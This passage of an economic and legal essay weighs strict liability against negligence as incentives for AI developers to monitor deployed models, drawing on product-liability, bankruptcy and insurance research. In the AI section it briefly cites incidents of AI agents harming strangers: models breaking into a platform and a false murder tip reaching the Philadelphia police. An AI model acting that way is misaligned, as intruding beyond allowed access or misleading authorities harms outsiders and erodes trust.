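Small-aircraft makers' liability costs rose from $24m in 1976 to $210m in 1986. Robert Martin compared the trend in fatal accidents from 1950 to 1969, before strict liability applied to these makers, with the trend from 1970 to 1989, when it did. The accident rate fell in both periods, but more slowly in the second. Martin's study comes closer than the others to comparing strict liability with negligence for the same product. But it had no group of aircraft that stayed under the old rule, and an accident rate that has already fallen a long way may well fall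 more slowly whatever the law is. Randy Nelson and James Drews concluded in 2008 that strict liability had raised the accident rate by depressing sales of new planes, so that people kept flying older, more dangerous ones.

John Graham measured carmakers' liability by the number of reported court cases about crashworthiness, which is how well a car protects people in a crash. He compared this with death rates from 1950 to 1988. Death rates were slightly higher when liability was higher, but the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Geistfeld objects that most suits settle before a court publishes anything. If fear of liability had made carmakers fix their cars and settle every case, Graham's measure would have shown no liability. Federal safety rules were also pushing every carmaker towards a common standard, which makes any separate effect of lawsuits hard to find.

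Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87. Richard Manning found that the vaccine stayed the same. By one estimate, the higher price caused by the litigation left more than a million children unvaccinated.

Studies like these would probably miss a modest improvement in safety. Suppose vehicle defects cause 5 per cent of road deaths and stricter liability prevents a fifth of those. Total deaths then fall by 1 per cent, which is 400 a year in a country with 40,000 road deaths. Ordinary changes in traffic, weather and drinking would hide a fall of that size.

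Shavell's theory also predicts much of what the researchers found. In his model, replacing negligence with strict liability reduces activity and adds hidden precautions, but leaves visible care unchanged. Deaths per mile or per hour flown would not reflect the fall in activity, and would reflect the hidden precautions only if they prevented many accidents.

### The end of suits over old aircraft

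Annual sales of small aircraft in the United States fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, while manufacturers kept paying claims over planes they had built decades earlier. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which stopped most suits against the maker of a small aircraft once the aircraft was 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used that cut-off to estimate how liability affected accidents.

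When liability moves from makers to users, both usually adjust, as Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) explains. But manufacturers could not redesign planes that had left the factory 18 years earlier, so Helland and Tabarrok's study mainly measures how owners and pilots responded. Its main estimate, quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), is that the end of manufacturers' liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6 per cent in the probability of an accident. Helland and Tabarrok attribute most of the fall to modest changes in how much people flew and how they flew.

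Shavell's model of drivers and pedestrians would predict this result. A pilot whose family can no longer sue the manufacturer bears more of the loss from a crash, and so has more reason to stay on the ground in bad conditions. The result is a reason to be cautious about making developers pay for all of a harm that users can also prevent. It has little bearing on harm to strangers, who can't protect themselves by using a product less.

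The study also can't settle the choice between strict liability and negligence, because the Act ended both kinds of suit. In an earlier draft, Helland and Tabarrok (2006) describe the Act as a move from strict liability to no liability. The accident figures don't show whether manufacturers stopped looking for faults in old planes.

The Act's exceptions might have affected how closely manufacturers monitored old planes. According to AVweb's *GARA*, people can still sue a manufacturer that knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration or concealed information from it. People who were not aboard can also sue. A manufacturer that finds a crack in an old wing and hides it therefore loses its protection, but one that never inspects old wings keeps that protection, much as under the actual-knowledge rule. A researcher could test the effect on monitoring by comparing how often manufacturers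 issued safety notices for planes just under and just over 18 years old.

### Research and new products

Finding out what a model does is a kind of research, so evidence on research spending may be more relevant to monitoring than counts of accidents. In a 1993 article, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending and the number of new products they introduced. Higher liability costs went with more research where those costs were low or moderate, but with less research where they were very high. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by about 15 per cent.

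Geistfeld argues that damages should lead to some increase in safety research, much as high wages encourage research into labour-saving machines, because companies look for ways to reduce any cost. But Viscusi and Moore's figures don't separate research into dangers from the development of new features, and companies with risky products may do more research for reasons other than liability. Their results suggest that moderate liability is compatible with a lot of research, but not that the research uncovered hazards.

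In a 2022 article, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied what happened when liability spread to a company's suppliers. Around 1990, after a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients whose implants had failed began suing DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each one. Litigation over silicone breast implants was growing at the same time, and several large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to patents for other medical devices. Patents for the materials themselves did not fall noticeably. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from most of these suits.

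A patent count doesn't show whether the lost implants would have been safe. The study does show that a supplier may withdraw from a market if it earns little there and can't control how customers use its products. A developer that publishes its model's weights is in a similar position, whereas one that hosts its model could respond to liability by monitoring a risky use instead of refusing to allow it.

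Some researchers have asked companies how they respond to liability. George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives at nine large manufacturers in the early 1980s. They concluded that liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, but that lawsuits gave designers no clear idea of what to change. In a 1987 survey of 101 senior executives, more than half said their companies had added safety features because of liability, and about a fifth said they had held back new products. Two other surveys from the period, which the same business group ran in consecutive years, produced markedly different results. Polinsky and Shavell disregard all such surveys because they don't measure accidents. But the executives' complaint that lawsuits gave them little guidance is relevant to monitoring, because a verdict that a product was unsafe seldom shows how its maker could have found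 out sooner.

### Whether markets and regulators already do the work

Polinsky and Shavell argue that the benefit of product liability is only the safety it adds to what markets and regulators already bring about. A company whose product injures its customers will lose sales, particularly if the product is popular enough for newspapers to report the injuries. Regulators also watch popular products closely. When Polinsky and Shavell wrote, the federal road safety agency had an annual budget of more than $856m, and the part of the Food and Drug Administration that reviews medicines employed about 3,000 people. On this view, the studies found little effect because markets and regulators had already brought about most of the safety that liability could have.

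Product liability is also expensive to run. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that legal expenses are about as large as the sums victims receive, and conclude that liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products. They would have courts consider whether consumers knew of the risk, whether regulators already controlled it, and whether the victim probably had insurance, rather than abolish liability everywhere.

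Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that the studies can't support a conclusion about product liability as a whole. Injured customers could already sue careless manufacturers for negligence before the 1960s, so the studies of cars, aircraft and vaccines measure only the further effect on safety of adding liability for defects. None measures how safe products would be if nobody could sue. Goldberg and Zipursky also think it is a mistake to treat suits, news and regulation as separate forces. A lawsuit can uncover a problem that reporters then publicise and regulators investigate, and without the suit the market might respond too late. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths before a recall.

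Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, answer that if suits spread much useful information, accident rates should have fallen as suits multiplied. They argue that the studies cast doubt on negligence too, and give the example of a soft-drink bottler. How fast the bottler cools its bottles affects whether they later crack, but a court may not know this or may be unable to check it. Under negligence, the bottler would take only the precautions a court would demand, while under strict liability it would also cool its bottles properly. If accidents did not fall when strict liability arrived, makers evidently ignored such hidden precautions. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that makers who ignored the threat of damages under strict liability were unlikely to have responded to it under negligence.

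Cooling bottles is a hidden precaution, like reading transcripts, so this argument, if right, undermines the main theoretical case for using strict liability to encourage monitoring. But it assumes that the new law really covered hidden precautions. It did for cracked bottles, which have a manufacturing defect. Suits over car designs and vaccines mostly depend on a safer design or a missing warning, so a precaution that the court can't recognise still brings the maker no legal benefit. It is therefore not very surprising that the growth of these suits led to few hidden precautions. Goldberg and Zipursky seem right that the studies offer little evidence about negligence, but they offer almost as little about pure strict liability.

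### Whether suits help companies learn sooner

The most direct evidence on discovery concerns car recalls. *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) examined recalls that followed lawsuits, including those over General Motors' ignition switches and Takata's airbags. *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), a summary by the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns for access to the courts, reports that recalls after litigation were on average four times larger than others, and that most involved more dangerous defects. Lawyers could question employees under oath, demand documents and hire engineers to take parts apart. In some cases they uncovered defects whose existence or extent the manufacturers had not known.

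Lawyers prefer cases with many victims and serious injuries, so recalls that follow suits would probably be larger even if the suits had no influence on them. Reynolds discusses six recalls in detail, but we can't observe what would have happened without the lawyers. The six cases explain how a suit can reveal a defect, but they don't establish how much sooner the manufacturer learned of it than it otherwise would have, or whether the prospect of a suit had already made the manufacturer look for it. General Motors had received complaints about its switches for years, and its failure to connect them seems to have been due more to a lack of will than a lack of means.

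Products seem to improve after recalls. Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, in *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, studied 27 carmakers between 1995 and 2011 and found that larger recalls led to fewer injuries and fewer recalls later, partly because the cars became more reliable. If lawsuits cause recalls and recalls cause improvement, then lawsuits make cars safer, but neither link is certain, and the study did not consider liability.

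A company may also delay a recall because of what it will cost. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) note that recalls often bring bad publicity and lost sales, though leaving a dangerous product on sale can lead to investigations and class actions. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) warns carmakers that plaintiffs' lawyers increasingly build class actions on a company's own recall documents and may cite them as proof that it knew of a defect before sale. Geistfeld cites research finding that news of a product suit reduced a company's stock market value by more than the suit would cost. This gives companies good reason to prevent defects but can also make them slow to admit one.

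Graham's five case studies of vehicle safety describe what companies did after a danger became known. He found no case in which liability was necessary for an improvement, since publicity or regulators would eventually have produced it, but in some cases liability seemed to bring the improvement sooner. Ford also modified older Pintos, whose fuel tanks could explode in a collision, although people might have taken this as an admission of guilt. If a defect injures people every month until somebody fixes it, an earlier fix may be liability's whole benefit, and a regression on annual deaths could easily miss it.

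The table sorts the studies by whether they compare the two liability rules and whether they measure discovery.

| Study | What it measured | Strict liability against negligence? | When makers learned of a danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin, small aircraft | Fatal accidents | Roughly, by comparing two periods | No |
| Graham, cars | Deaths, plus five case histories | No, it tracked the volume of court cases | Informally, in the case histories |
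| Manning, vaccine | Suits and changes to the vaccine | No | No |
| Helland and Tabarrok, old aircraft | Accidents and pilots' behaviour | No, it compared liability with none | No |
| Viscusi and Moore, manufacturers | Research and new products | No | No |
| Galasso and Luo, implants | Patents | No | No |
| Reynolds, car recalls | Size and seriousness of recalls | No | Partly, from what suits uncovered |

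### How much carries over to AI

Polinsky and Shavell's doubts apply only when the injured people are customers. Like Weil, they think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, because the company doesn't expect to lose sales as a result. A pizza parlour whose food makes people ill will lose customers, but it will probably sell as many pizzas as before if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2bn in the quarter of the Exxon Valdez oil spill to $23.6bn in the next.

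Many victims of AI agents are strangers in this sense, such as the Philadelphia police and the platform that OpenAI's models broke into. The studies of aircraft, cars and vaccines mostly concern people who bought or used the product, so they provide little evidence about whether liability reduces harm to outsiders. AI is also less regulated than aviation. The National Transportation Safety Board has to investigate every American civil aircraft accident, while Ramakrishnan calls the regulation of developing and releasing general-purpose models "anemic". If liability added little to aircraft safety because the FAA had already done so much, it could add more where no equivalent agency exists.

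Even a developer's own customers may exert less pressure for safety than car buyers do. Geistfeld's example is an unsafe product that doubles the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Suppose those are the risks of each use, and a customer thinks a product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. After a thousand uses without an accident, the customer should still put the chance that it is unsafe at about 47 per cent. A developer that hosts its model and handles ten million uses would expect about 1,000 accidents if the model were safe and 2,000 if it were unsafe. It could tell the difference almost at once if it recognised the accidents in its logs. Few carmakers of the 1970s had records like that, so liability may now do more for safety by making companies check their records.

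Finding a defect is also more valuable when the developer can fix it by updating a hosted model. A carmaker has to trace the owners and persuade them to visit a garage. But each model update can introduce behaviour that earlier tests did not cover, so a developer that monitored thoroughly in March may know little about the model it runs in June.

Lawsuits may be a worse way to discover defects in AI than in cars, at least at first. An engineer working for a crash victim can buy the same part from a scrapyard. Outsiders usually can't get an old version of a hosted model, and the logs belong to the developer, so a victim's lawyers need a court to order access to both. Once they have the logs, though, they may be able to trace the model's behaviour far more precisely than an engineer could reconstruct a crash.

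Research on AI liability has so far consisted largely of economic models, like the one about doctors checking an AI's answers, and legal argument, like Ramakrishnan's. Courts have decided too few cases for researchers to compare harm before and after a change in the law. But developers' logs would allow a more direct study of monitoring than car or aircraft records did, because the logs show when misconduct happened. Researchers could measure delays in discovery, like Anthropic's with the false murder tip, and compare them under different liability rules.

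Europe's new Directive may let researchers compare how developers monitor new and older models, since it will cover the new ones but generally not the older ones. But a developer will probably monitor both with the same staff and tools, which would blur the comparison. Researchers would also have to include incidents that outsiders found first, because a developer that never looked would have found none itself.

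## Harm that a developer cannot pay for, or that appears too late

The running example so far assumes that the developer can pay whatever it owes. A company that causes more harm than it can pay for goes bankrupt, and its victims share what is left. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Liability is also less effective when harm takes so long to appear that the company has closed or the evidence is gone.

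### What a company with too little money has at stake

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) starts with a person who owns $30,000 and causes an accident that does $100,000 of harm. That person loses only $30,000, the same as if the accident had done $30,000 of harm. Similarly, an electricity company with $100m might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of harm, because the company can lose only its $100m.

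In Shavell's model of care, a company spends x on precautions and causes harm h with probability p(x). Suppose its assets, A, are less than h. The socially optimal x minimises x + p(x)h, but a strictly liable company minimises x + p(x)A because it cannot pay more than A. It therefore spends too little on precautions, and if A is small enough it spends nothing.

Under negligence, a company takes due care once the cost of that care, x₀, is less than the minimum of x + p(x)A, which is the least it could expect to pay if it were careless. Shavell proves that this happens while A is below h, when a strictly liable company would still take too little care. The difference arises because due care frees a company from liability under negligence but only makes liability less likely under strict liability.

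In the running example, a dangerous model does $100m of harm, which may be more than the developer has. Shavell assumes that precautions take effort instead of money, so they don't reduce what is left for victims. On that assumption, a developer with $52m that doesn't monitor has a 20 per cent chance of losing all of it, an expected loss of $10.4m. Under a duty to investigate, monitoring and fixing cost it $10m on average, so it monitors. Under strict liability, it also has a 2 per cent chance of losing the $52m even after the fix. This raises the cost of monitoring to $11.04m, so it doesn't monitor.

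A duty to investigate leads the developer to monitor once its assets exceed $50m, while strict liability does so only once they exceed about $55.6m. Below $50m, neither rule leads the developer to monitor, although monitoring would still save society $8m.

Strict liability also does less to limit deployment when a company has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. If the company can pay for only half of the harm that remains after it takes due care, it will deploy too much, though still less than it would under negligence.

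### When negligence loses its advantage

The thresholds of $50m and $55.6m differ because the fix does not prevent all harm. If it did, they would be equal. If the fix left a 40 per cent chance of harm instead of 10 per cent, a strictly liable developer would need about $83.3m before it monitored, while the threshold under a duty to investigate would stay at $50m. Negligence therefore has its greatest advantage over strict liability when developers can find dangers but can do little to reduce them.

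That advantage also depends on accurate courts. If courts recognise only 80 per cent of failures to monitor, a developer needs $62.5m before the duty affects its choice, which is more than strict liability requires. With the original fix, the two rules have the same threshold when courts recognise 90 per cent.

| Assets needed before the developer monitors | Duty to investigate | Strict liability |
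|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $50m | $55.6m |
| Fix leaves a 40% chance of harm | $50m | $83.3m |
| Courts recognise 80% of failures to monitor | $62.5m | $55.6m |
| Developer pays for precautions out of its assets | $50m | $51.8m |

The last row drops Shavell's assumption about effort. A developer that has spent $34m on monitoring and a fix has $34m less to lose if harm follows anyway. So victims in effect pay part of the cost of its precautions, which makes precautions cheaper for a strictly liable developer.

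This effect can lead to too much care. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that a strictly liable company at risk of bankruptcy may take too little care or too much, and that richer companies don't always take more care. Suppose a developer has exactly $100m and faces a 20 per cent chance of causing $100m of harm. Spending $5m would cut the chance to 15.5 per cent. That prevents only $4.5m of expected harm, so the precaution costs more than it saves. But the developer's expected loss, including the $5m, falls from $20m to about $19.7m, because in a disaster it would have lost the $5m anyway. It therefore buys the precaution, which a negligence court would not have required.

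*On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes that a judgment-proof company takes more care under negligence when care takes effort, but can take more under strict liability when care costs money. Monitoring costs money, so Shavell's ranking is less secure for AI than it first appears. But the effect is large only if precautions use up much of what a company owns, as they might at a start-up that has to retrain its only model. At a large developer, the cost of a monitoring team would barely change how much is left to compensate victims.

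### Harm that is rare and very large

Lawyers and insurers use "long-tail harm" to mean either rare, enormous losses or injuries that appear long after their cause. The first kind raises Shavell's problem. Under strict liability, a developer with assets A that might cause harm h takes into account only about A/h of that harm. If it has $50bn and could cause $1tn of harm, that share is 5 per cent, so it will take only precautions that prevent at least $20 of expected harm for each dollar spent. If the chance of such a harm is one in 1,000, monitoring that removed the danger would be worth $1bn to society but only $50m to the developer.

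Ramakrishnan considers this a strong reason to reject strict liability for catastrophic harm, whether a user or the model itself intends it. In his example, a developer with less than $1tn can release a model in two ways. One has a 1 per cent risk of causing $1tn of property damage, while the other has a 1 per cent risk of causing $5tn and is considerably more profitable. A strictly liable developer has no reason to choose the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, and Ramakrishnan argues that even a modestly better chance of this is a significant incentive when so much is at stake.

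Whether this incentive changes the developer's choice depends on how much more profitable the dangerous release is. A developer with $500bn and a 1 per cent chance of losing it all has an expected loss of $5bn. If the safer release raises its chance of persuading a jury by ten percentage points, the improvement is worth $500m. If the dangerous release would earn $2bn more, the developer will still choose it.

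Ramakrishnan also gives a more detailed example, in which a developer with $5bn could cause $200bn of harm. It can choose among three safety regimes costing $10m, $50m and $200m. He writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two better regimes. The table shows the expected costs.

| Safety regime | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Cost to the developer if it is liable | Cost if a court excuses it |
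|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4bn | $100m | $0 |
| Basic, $10m | 1% | $2.01bn | $60m | $10m |
| Advanced, $50m | 0.5% | $1.05bn | $75m | $50m |
| Comprehensive, $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m | $200m |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a strictly liable developer chooses the basic one. It makes the same choice if a negligence court requires the comprehensive regime, because it would rather accept an expected cost of $60m than spend $200m to avoid liability. If the court requires only the advanced regime, the developer adopts it, because it costs $50m. Negligence therefore leads to more monitoring than strict liability here only if the court requires less than is best for society. The developer would choose the comprehensive regime only if its assets exceeded $30bn under negligence or $37.5bn under strict liability.

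Some developers have that much. Investors have valued OpenAI and Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars each, and Google's parent company is worth trillions. Most of a young company's valuation is a guess about future profits, which victims can't collect. But its owners lose that value if a catastrophe ends the business, so they have far more at stake than the company's cash. In this example, either rule would lead these developers to adopt the best regime. The problem is much worse for small companies, including those that adapt a published model and release their own version.

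Negligence has an advantage over strict liability only if a careful developer keeps its assets after an accident. If customers and investors desert the developer in the running example after any serious harm, whatever a court later decides, it loses everything even if it monitored. The threshold under a duty to investigate then rises to $55.6m, the same as under strict liability. If customers forgive a developer that took care, the difference between the rules returns. Ramakrishnan quotes a summary of research which found that the risk to a company's reputation from lawsuits deters it more than the money it might have to pay. But a bankrupt company has no customers left to lose, so reputation adds little to the deterrent against the largest harms.

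Bankruptcy also limits what the company's managers can lose. A founder with most of their wealth in the company's shares loses that wealth whether the disaster costs $1tn or $5tn. Staff paid partly in share options have less to lose, because options can't fall below zero but can become very valuable if a gamble succeeds. Managers may also care about the harm itself. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be a mistake to assume either that AI companies act purely out of self-interest or that they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

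He also argues that negligence gives a company's chief lawyer more influence, because the lawyer can tell the company's leaders that better testing and safeguards offer some protection from ruin. Under strict liability the lawyer can't say this, so more decisions fall to executives and programmers who may worry less about risk. This seems plausible, though the lawyer's advice would favour precautions that look good in court.

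This depends on juries giving developers credit for precautions after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan calls a developer's chance of persuading them "meaningful (albeit small)" under his proposal, which lets juries infer carelessness from a malfunction. If juries in the running example blamed nine in ten developers that had monitored properly, the threshold under a duty to investigate would be about $54.9m, almost the same as under strict liability. A mass disaster also brings many lawsuits. Suppose ten juries each hear a tenth of a trillion-dollar claim against a developer with $100bn. If it has an 80 per cent chance of persuading each jury independently, it has only an 11 per cent chance of persuading all ten, and a single loss would bankrupt it. Juries that see the same evidence would probably agree more often than that, and a court might combine the cases, but the developer's odds would still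 be worse than in a single ordinary suit.

Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore sound in theory, but negligence has a smaller advantage than his examples suggest. His argument is strongest for precautions that limit the size of a disaster, such as releasing a dangerous model to a few customers first. A strictly liable developer that would go bankrupt even if it limited the harm gains nothing from doing so, but it does gain from making the disaster less likely. Monitoring can do both, since a developer that spots a fault early may prevent the harm or stop it from spreading.

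### Harm that appears years later

A company can also avoid paying for harm even when it could easily afford to. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that economists had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof" as synonyms, and propose distinguishing companies that escape lawsuits from companies that can't pay. The difference matters because higher damages can make up for lawsuits that never happen, but can't extract money a company doesn't have. Harm that appears after many years can cause both problems.

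Even a company that expects to pay in full will care less about a payment that is far off. If it discounts future costs at 8 per cent a year, $100m due in eight years counts as $54m today. In the running example, the company would then monitor under a duty to investigate but not under strict liability. If the payment is due in ten years, it counts as $46m, and the company would not monitor under either rule. Society has reason to use a lower discount rate. At 2 per cent a year, $100m of harm ten years away counts as $82m, and monitoring would save society about $4.8m.

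The developer may also no longer exist when the harm appears. If it has a 3 per cent chance of closing each year, strict liability stops inducing monitoring when the harm is more than about five and a half years away, and a duty to investigate stops inducing it at about six and a half years. The managers who decided whether to monitor will probably have left sooner. Young technology companies often sell themselves to larger ones, and in American law a buyer that takes only a company's assets usually doesn't take on its liability to people who fall ill later.

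A victim who sues ten years after talking to a chatbot may also find that the developer has deleted the logs and retired the model. This loss of evidence weakens a negligence claim more than a strict liability claim, because the victim must also prove breach. In the eight-year example, a duty to investigate keeps its advantage over strict liability only if courts still recognise about 93 per cent of failures to monitor.

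Finally, the law limits how long victims have to sue. Many American courts count from when a victim discovers the injury, or should have, which helps people whose diseases develop slowly. Other laws count from the sale, such as the 18-year limit for small aircraft. Europe's new Directive generally ends a maker's liability ten years after a product reaches the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

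Asbestos litigation involved all of these problems. Clarence Borel, whose suit led to the ruling that manufacturers must have an expert's knowledge of their products, started work as an insulator in 1936 and became too ill to continue in 1969. Discounting at 8 per cent a year, a manufacturer in 1936 would have valued a dollar owed in 1969 at about eight cents. By the time large numbers of workers fell ill, many manufacturers couldn't pay the accumulated claims. Johns-Manville, the largest of these manufacturers, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with more than 16,000 suits against it. The trust that took over its debts to victims soon ran short of money, and by the mid-1990s it was paying 10 per cent of the value it put on each claim.

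AI could cause delayed harm. A model might write software with a subtle security flaw that thieves exploit only years later, or a chatbot might slowly worsen the mental health of some of its users. A developer could study its logs for early signs, as asbestos companies could have examined their workers' lungs. But if it expects the harm to surface after a decade, then under either rule the prospect of damages gives it little reason to look.

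### How companies respond when they stand to lose less

The best evidence on companies that can't pay comes from Texas oil and gas drillers. In 2001 the state passed a law that in effect required every driller to post a bond, a financial guarantee against environmental damage. Insurers priced the bonds according to each driller's finances and safety record (American Economic Association, *Risky business*, 2019). *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) uses the change to measure how much bankruptcy had been shielding small drillers.

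The requirement took effect in March 2002, and each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose when to comply. Boomhower reports in the study's online appendix that the share of companies leaving the industry rose by five to seven percentage points, from about 10 per cent. The share rose by about ten points among the smallest fifth of companies and hardly changed among the largest fifth.

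The number of orphan wells, which owners abandon without plugging, fell by 65 per cent for each lease that a departing company had operated, and by 76 per cent among the smallest 80 per cent of companies. Violations of the state's water protection rules fell by 25 per cent overall and 33 per cent among the smaller companies. Well blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active rigs. The estimated fall in blowouts is 51 per cent when the comparison includes neighbouring Louisiana, which didn't change its rules.

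These large effects support Shavell's prediction that companies with little to lose take too many risks. Some of the improvement came from careless companies leaving and larger ones with better records taking over their production. The study isn't evidence for either liability rule over the other, because the law changed how much money drillers had at stake, not what a victim had to prove. It also measured damage instead of inspections, so it can't show whether the remaining drillers looked harder for leaks.

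The problem has since returned. Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells by April 2026, up 37 per cent in a year, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas’s orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026). A company with 100 or more wells needs a bond of only $250,000, while plugging a single deep shale well can cost as much as $300,000, by an estimate reported in the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*.

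Large companies can also limit what they stand to lose by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary, a separate company they own. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) studies a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, which made it harder for the government to charge a parent company for cleaning up an insolvent subsidiary's pollution. Before the decision, federal courts in some regions held parents liable fairly readily, while others already took the narrower view. Akey and Appel compared factories in the two groups of regions before and after the decision, including factories that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies.

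In the five years after the decision, factories whose parent companies had gained protection released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground than other factories. They also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer pollution-reducing changes to their equipment and processes. Akey and Appel found no clear change in output or employment, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more activity. The effect was strongest among subsidiaries closest to insolvency and companies whose executive pay rewarded volatile share prices.

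The cleanup law imposes strict liability, so the study shows that strict liability deters less when a parent company's money is out of reach. But the study is harder to apply to monitoring, because Akey and Appel found no sign that factories made fewer changes to their operating practices, such as better record-keeping. The factories cut back on fixing pollution, which cost more, but apparently kept recording it.

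Other research suggests that companies organize themselves with liability in mind. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that a long delay between exposure and disease gives companies time to move hazardous work into separate firms that will have little money when the claims arrive. They link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to a substantial change in the number of small corporations entering risky industries. Small firms may have entered for other reasons, such as a general move towards contracting out, so this is weaker evidence than the Texas study.

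The same thing seems to happen with old oil wells. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks to smaller, undercapitalized* (2026) reports that, in records from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, large companies pass low-value wells to smaller, less profitable ones, and that these transfers are associated with greater environmental risk. In the chemical industry, the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* links each extra layer of corporate hierarchy to a 39 per cent increase in toxic emissions. This doesn't prove that the layers cause pollution, since companies with dirtier factories have more reason to add them.

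An AI developer could do something similar by licensing its riskiest uses to a thinly funded start-up. The developer would keep most of the revenue, while the start-up faced the lawsuits. The start-up would also hold many of the records of what the model did, and if the start-up failed, there might be nobody left to read them. This arrangement protects the developer less if victims can sue it directly. They generally can under negligence if the developer's own carelessness contributed to the harm, and they could under Weil's version of strict liability.

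## Insurance, required assets and punitive damages

When a developer can't pay for the harm it may cause, a legislature can require it to hold more assets, make it buy insurance, or let juries award punitive damages against it for disasters that nearly happened. All three would leave more money for victims, but they don't all give the developer more reason to monitor its model.

### Requiring developers to own enough

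In the running example, a strictly liable developer monitors only if it has more than about $55.6m to lose. A law could require developers to have at least $56m before releasing a model, rather than the full $100m of possible harm. But *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) treats what people own as fixed, so in its model an asset requirement makes nobody more careful. The requirement only keeps out those with the least to lose, who would have taken the least care.

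Suppose a developer with $40m has a model worth $15m to it. It will release the model without monitoring because it expects to lose only $8m, but society ends up $5m worse off. An asset requirement that keeps the developer out prevents that loss. If the model is worth $25m, however, releasing it unmonitored leaves society $5m better off, and keeping the developer out prevents that gain. Shavell finds that, because of such cases, the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm.

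Unlike the people in his model, companies can raise money. If investors put another $16m into the developer with the $25m model, it has enough at stake to monitor, and society's gain rises to $13m. An asset requirement can therefore lead a developer to monitor when the shortfall is small, but not when the potential harm is $1tn, which hardly any company could cover.

### Requiring insurance

Shavell illustrates compulsory insurance with a person who has $100,000 and a 1 per cent chance of causing $1m of harm. Without insurance, a precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves that person $100 on average. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, and the insurer lowers the premium for people who take the precaution, the saving rises to $500.

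The same thing happens in the running example if the insurer can see whether the developer monitors. A developer with $45m has too little to lose for either liability rule to make it monitor. If it must buy cover for the full $100m, its average cost is again $20m without monitoring and $12m with it, so it monitors.

Insurance may make a developer less likely to monitor if the insurer can't see what the developer does. Suppose a strictly liable developer has $60m and would monitor without insurance, but the law requires its cover and remaining assets to add up to $100m. If the insurer expects it not to monitor, $50m of cover costs $10m, which leaves the developer with only $50m to lose. On average, not monitoring then costs it $10m and monitoring costs it $11m, so it doesn't monitor. If the insurer had expected it to monitor, the premium would have been about $0.8m and the developer would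 have monitored.

Shavell concludes that the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe how careful their clients are, but may do worse if they can't. He also suggests that banning liability insurance could make cautious people more careful. His argument for these requirements applies to harm to outsiders, not to customers. Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* considers precautions that limit the size of a harm instead of its likelihood. Monitoring after release is often this kind of precaution, because it stops a fault before it spreads. Kim and Koh find that, with such precautions, it can be best to bar people from the activity if they can't pay for the harm they might cause.

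Weil would require developers to hold more insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities. He argues that insurers would judge the risk more cautiously than developers. The developer that put the chance of danger at 5 per cent, when it was really 20 per cent, didn't monitor under strict liability. If an insurer that knows the true figure charges it $20m for cover without monitoring, the developer will monitor, because monitoring costs only $6m by its own estimate. This is an advantage over liability alone if the insurer judges the risk better than the developer does.

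### When insurers reduce risk

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers prevent more harm than they encourage. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the answer, though it didn't fund the research. He finds insurance most promising for preventing rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders, because customers and ordinary competition do least to prevent these.

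Insurers can inspect a policyholder, set its premium individually, or refuse cover unless it adopts certain practices. They make more effort with a few large policies than with many small ones, and industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100m get far more attention. Specialist insurers do better than general ones. So do mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders, because members who share the cost of one another's accidents have reason to police one another. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who let an insurer monitor them became 30 per cent safer.

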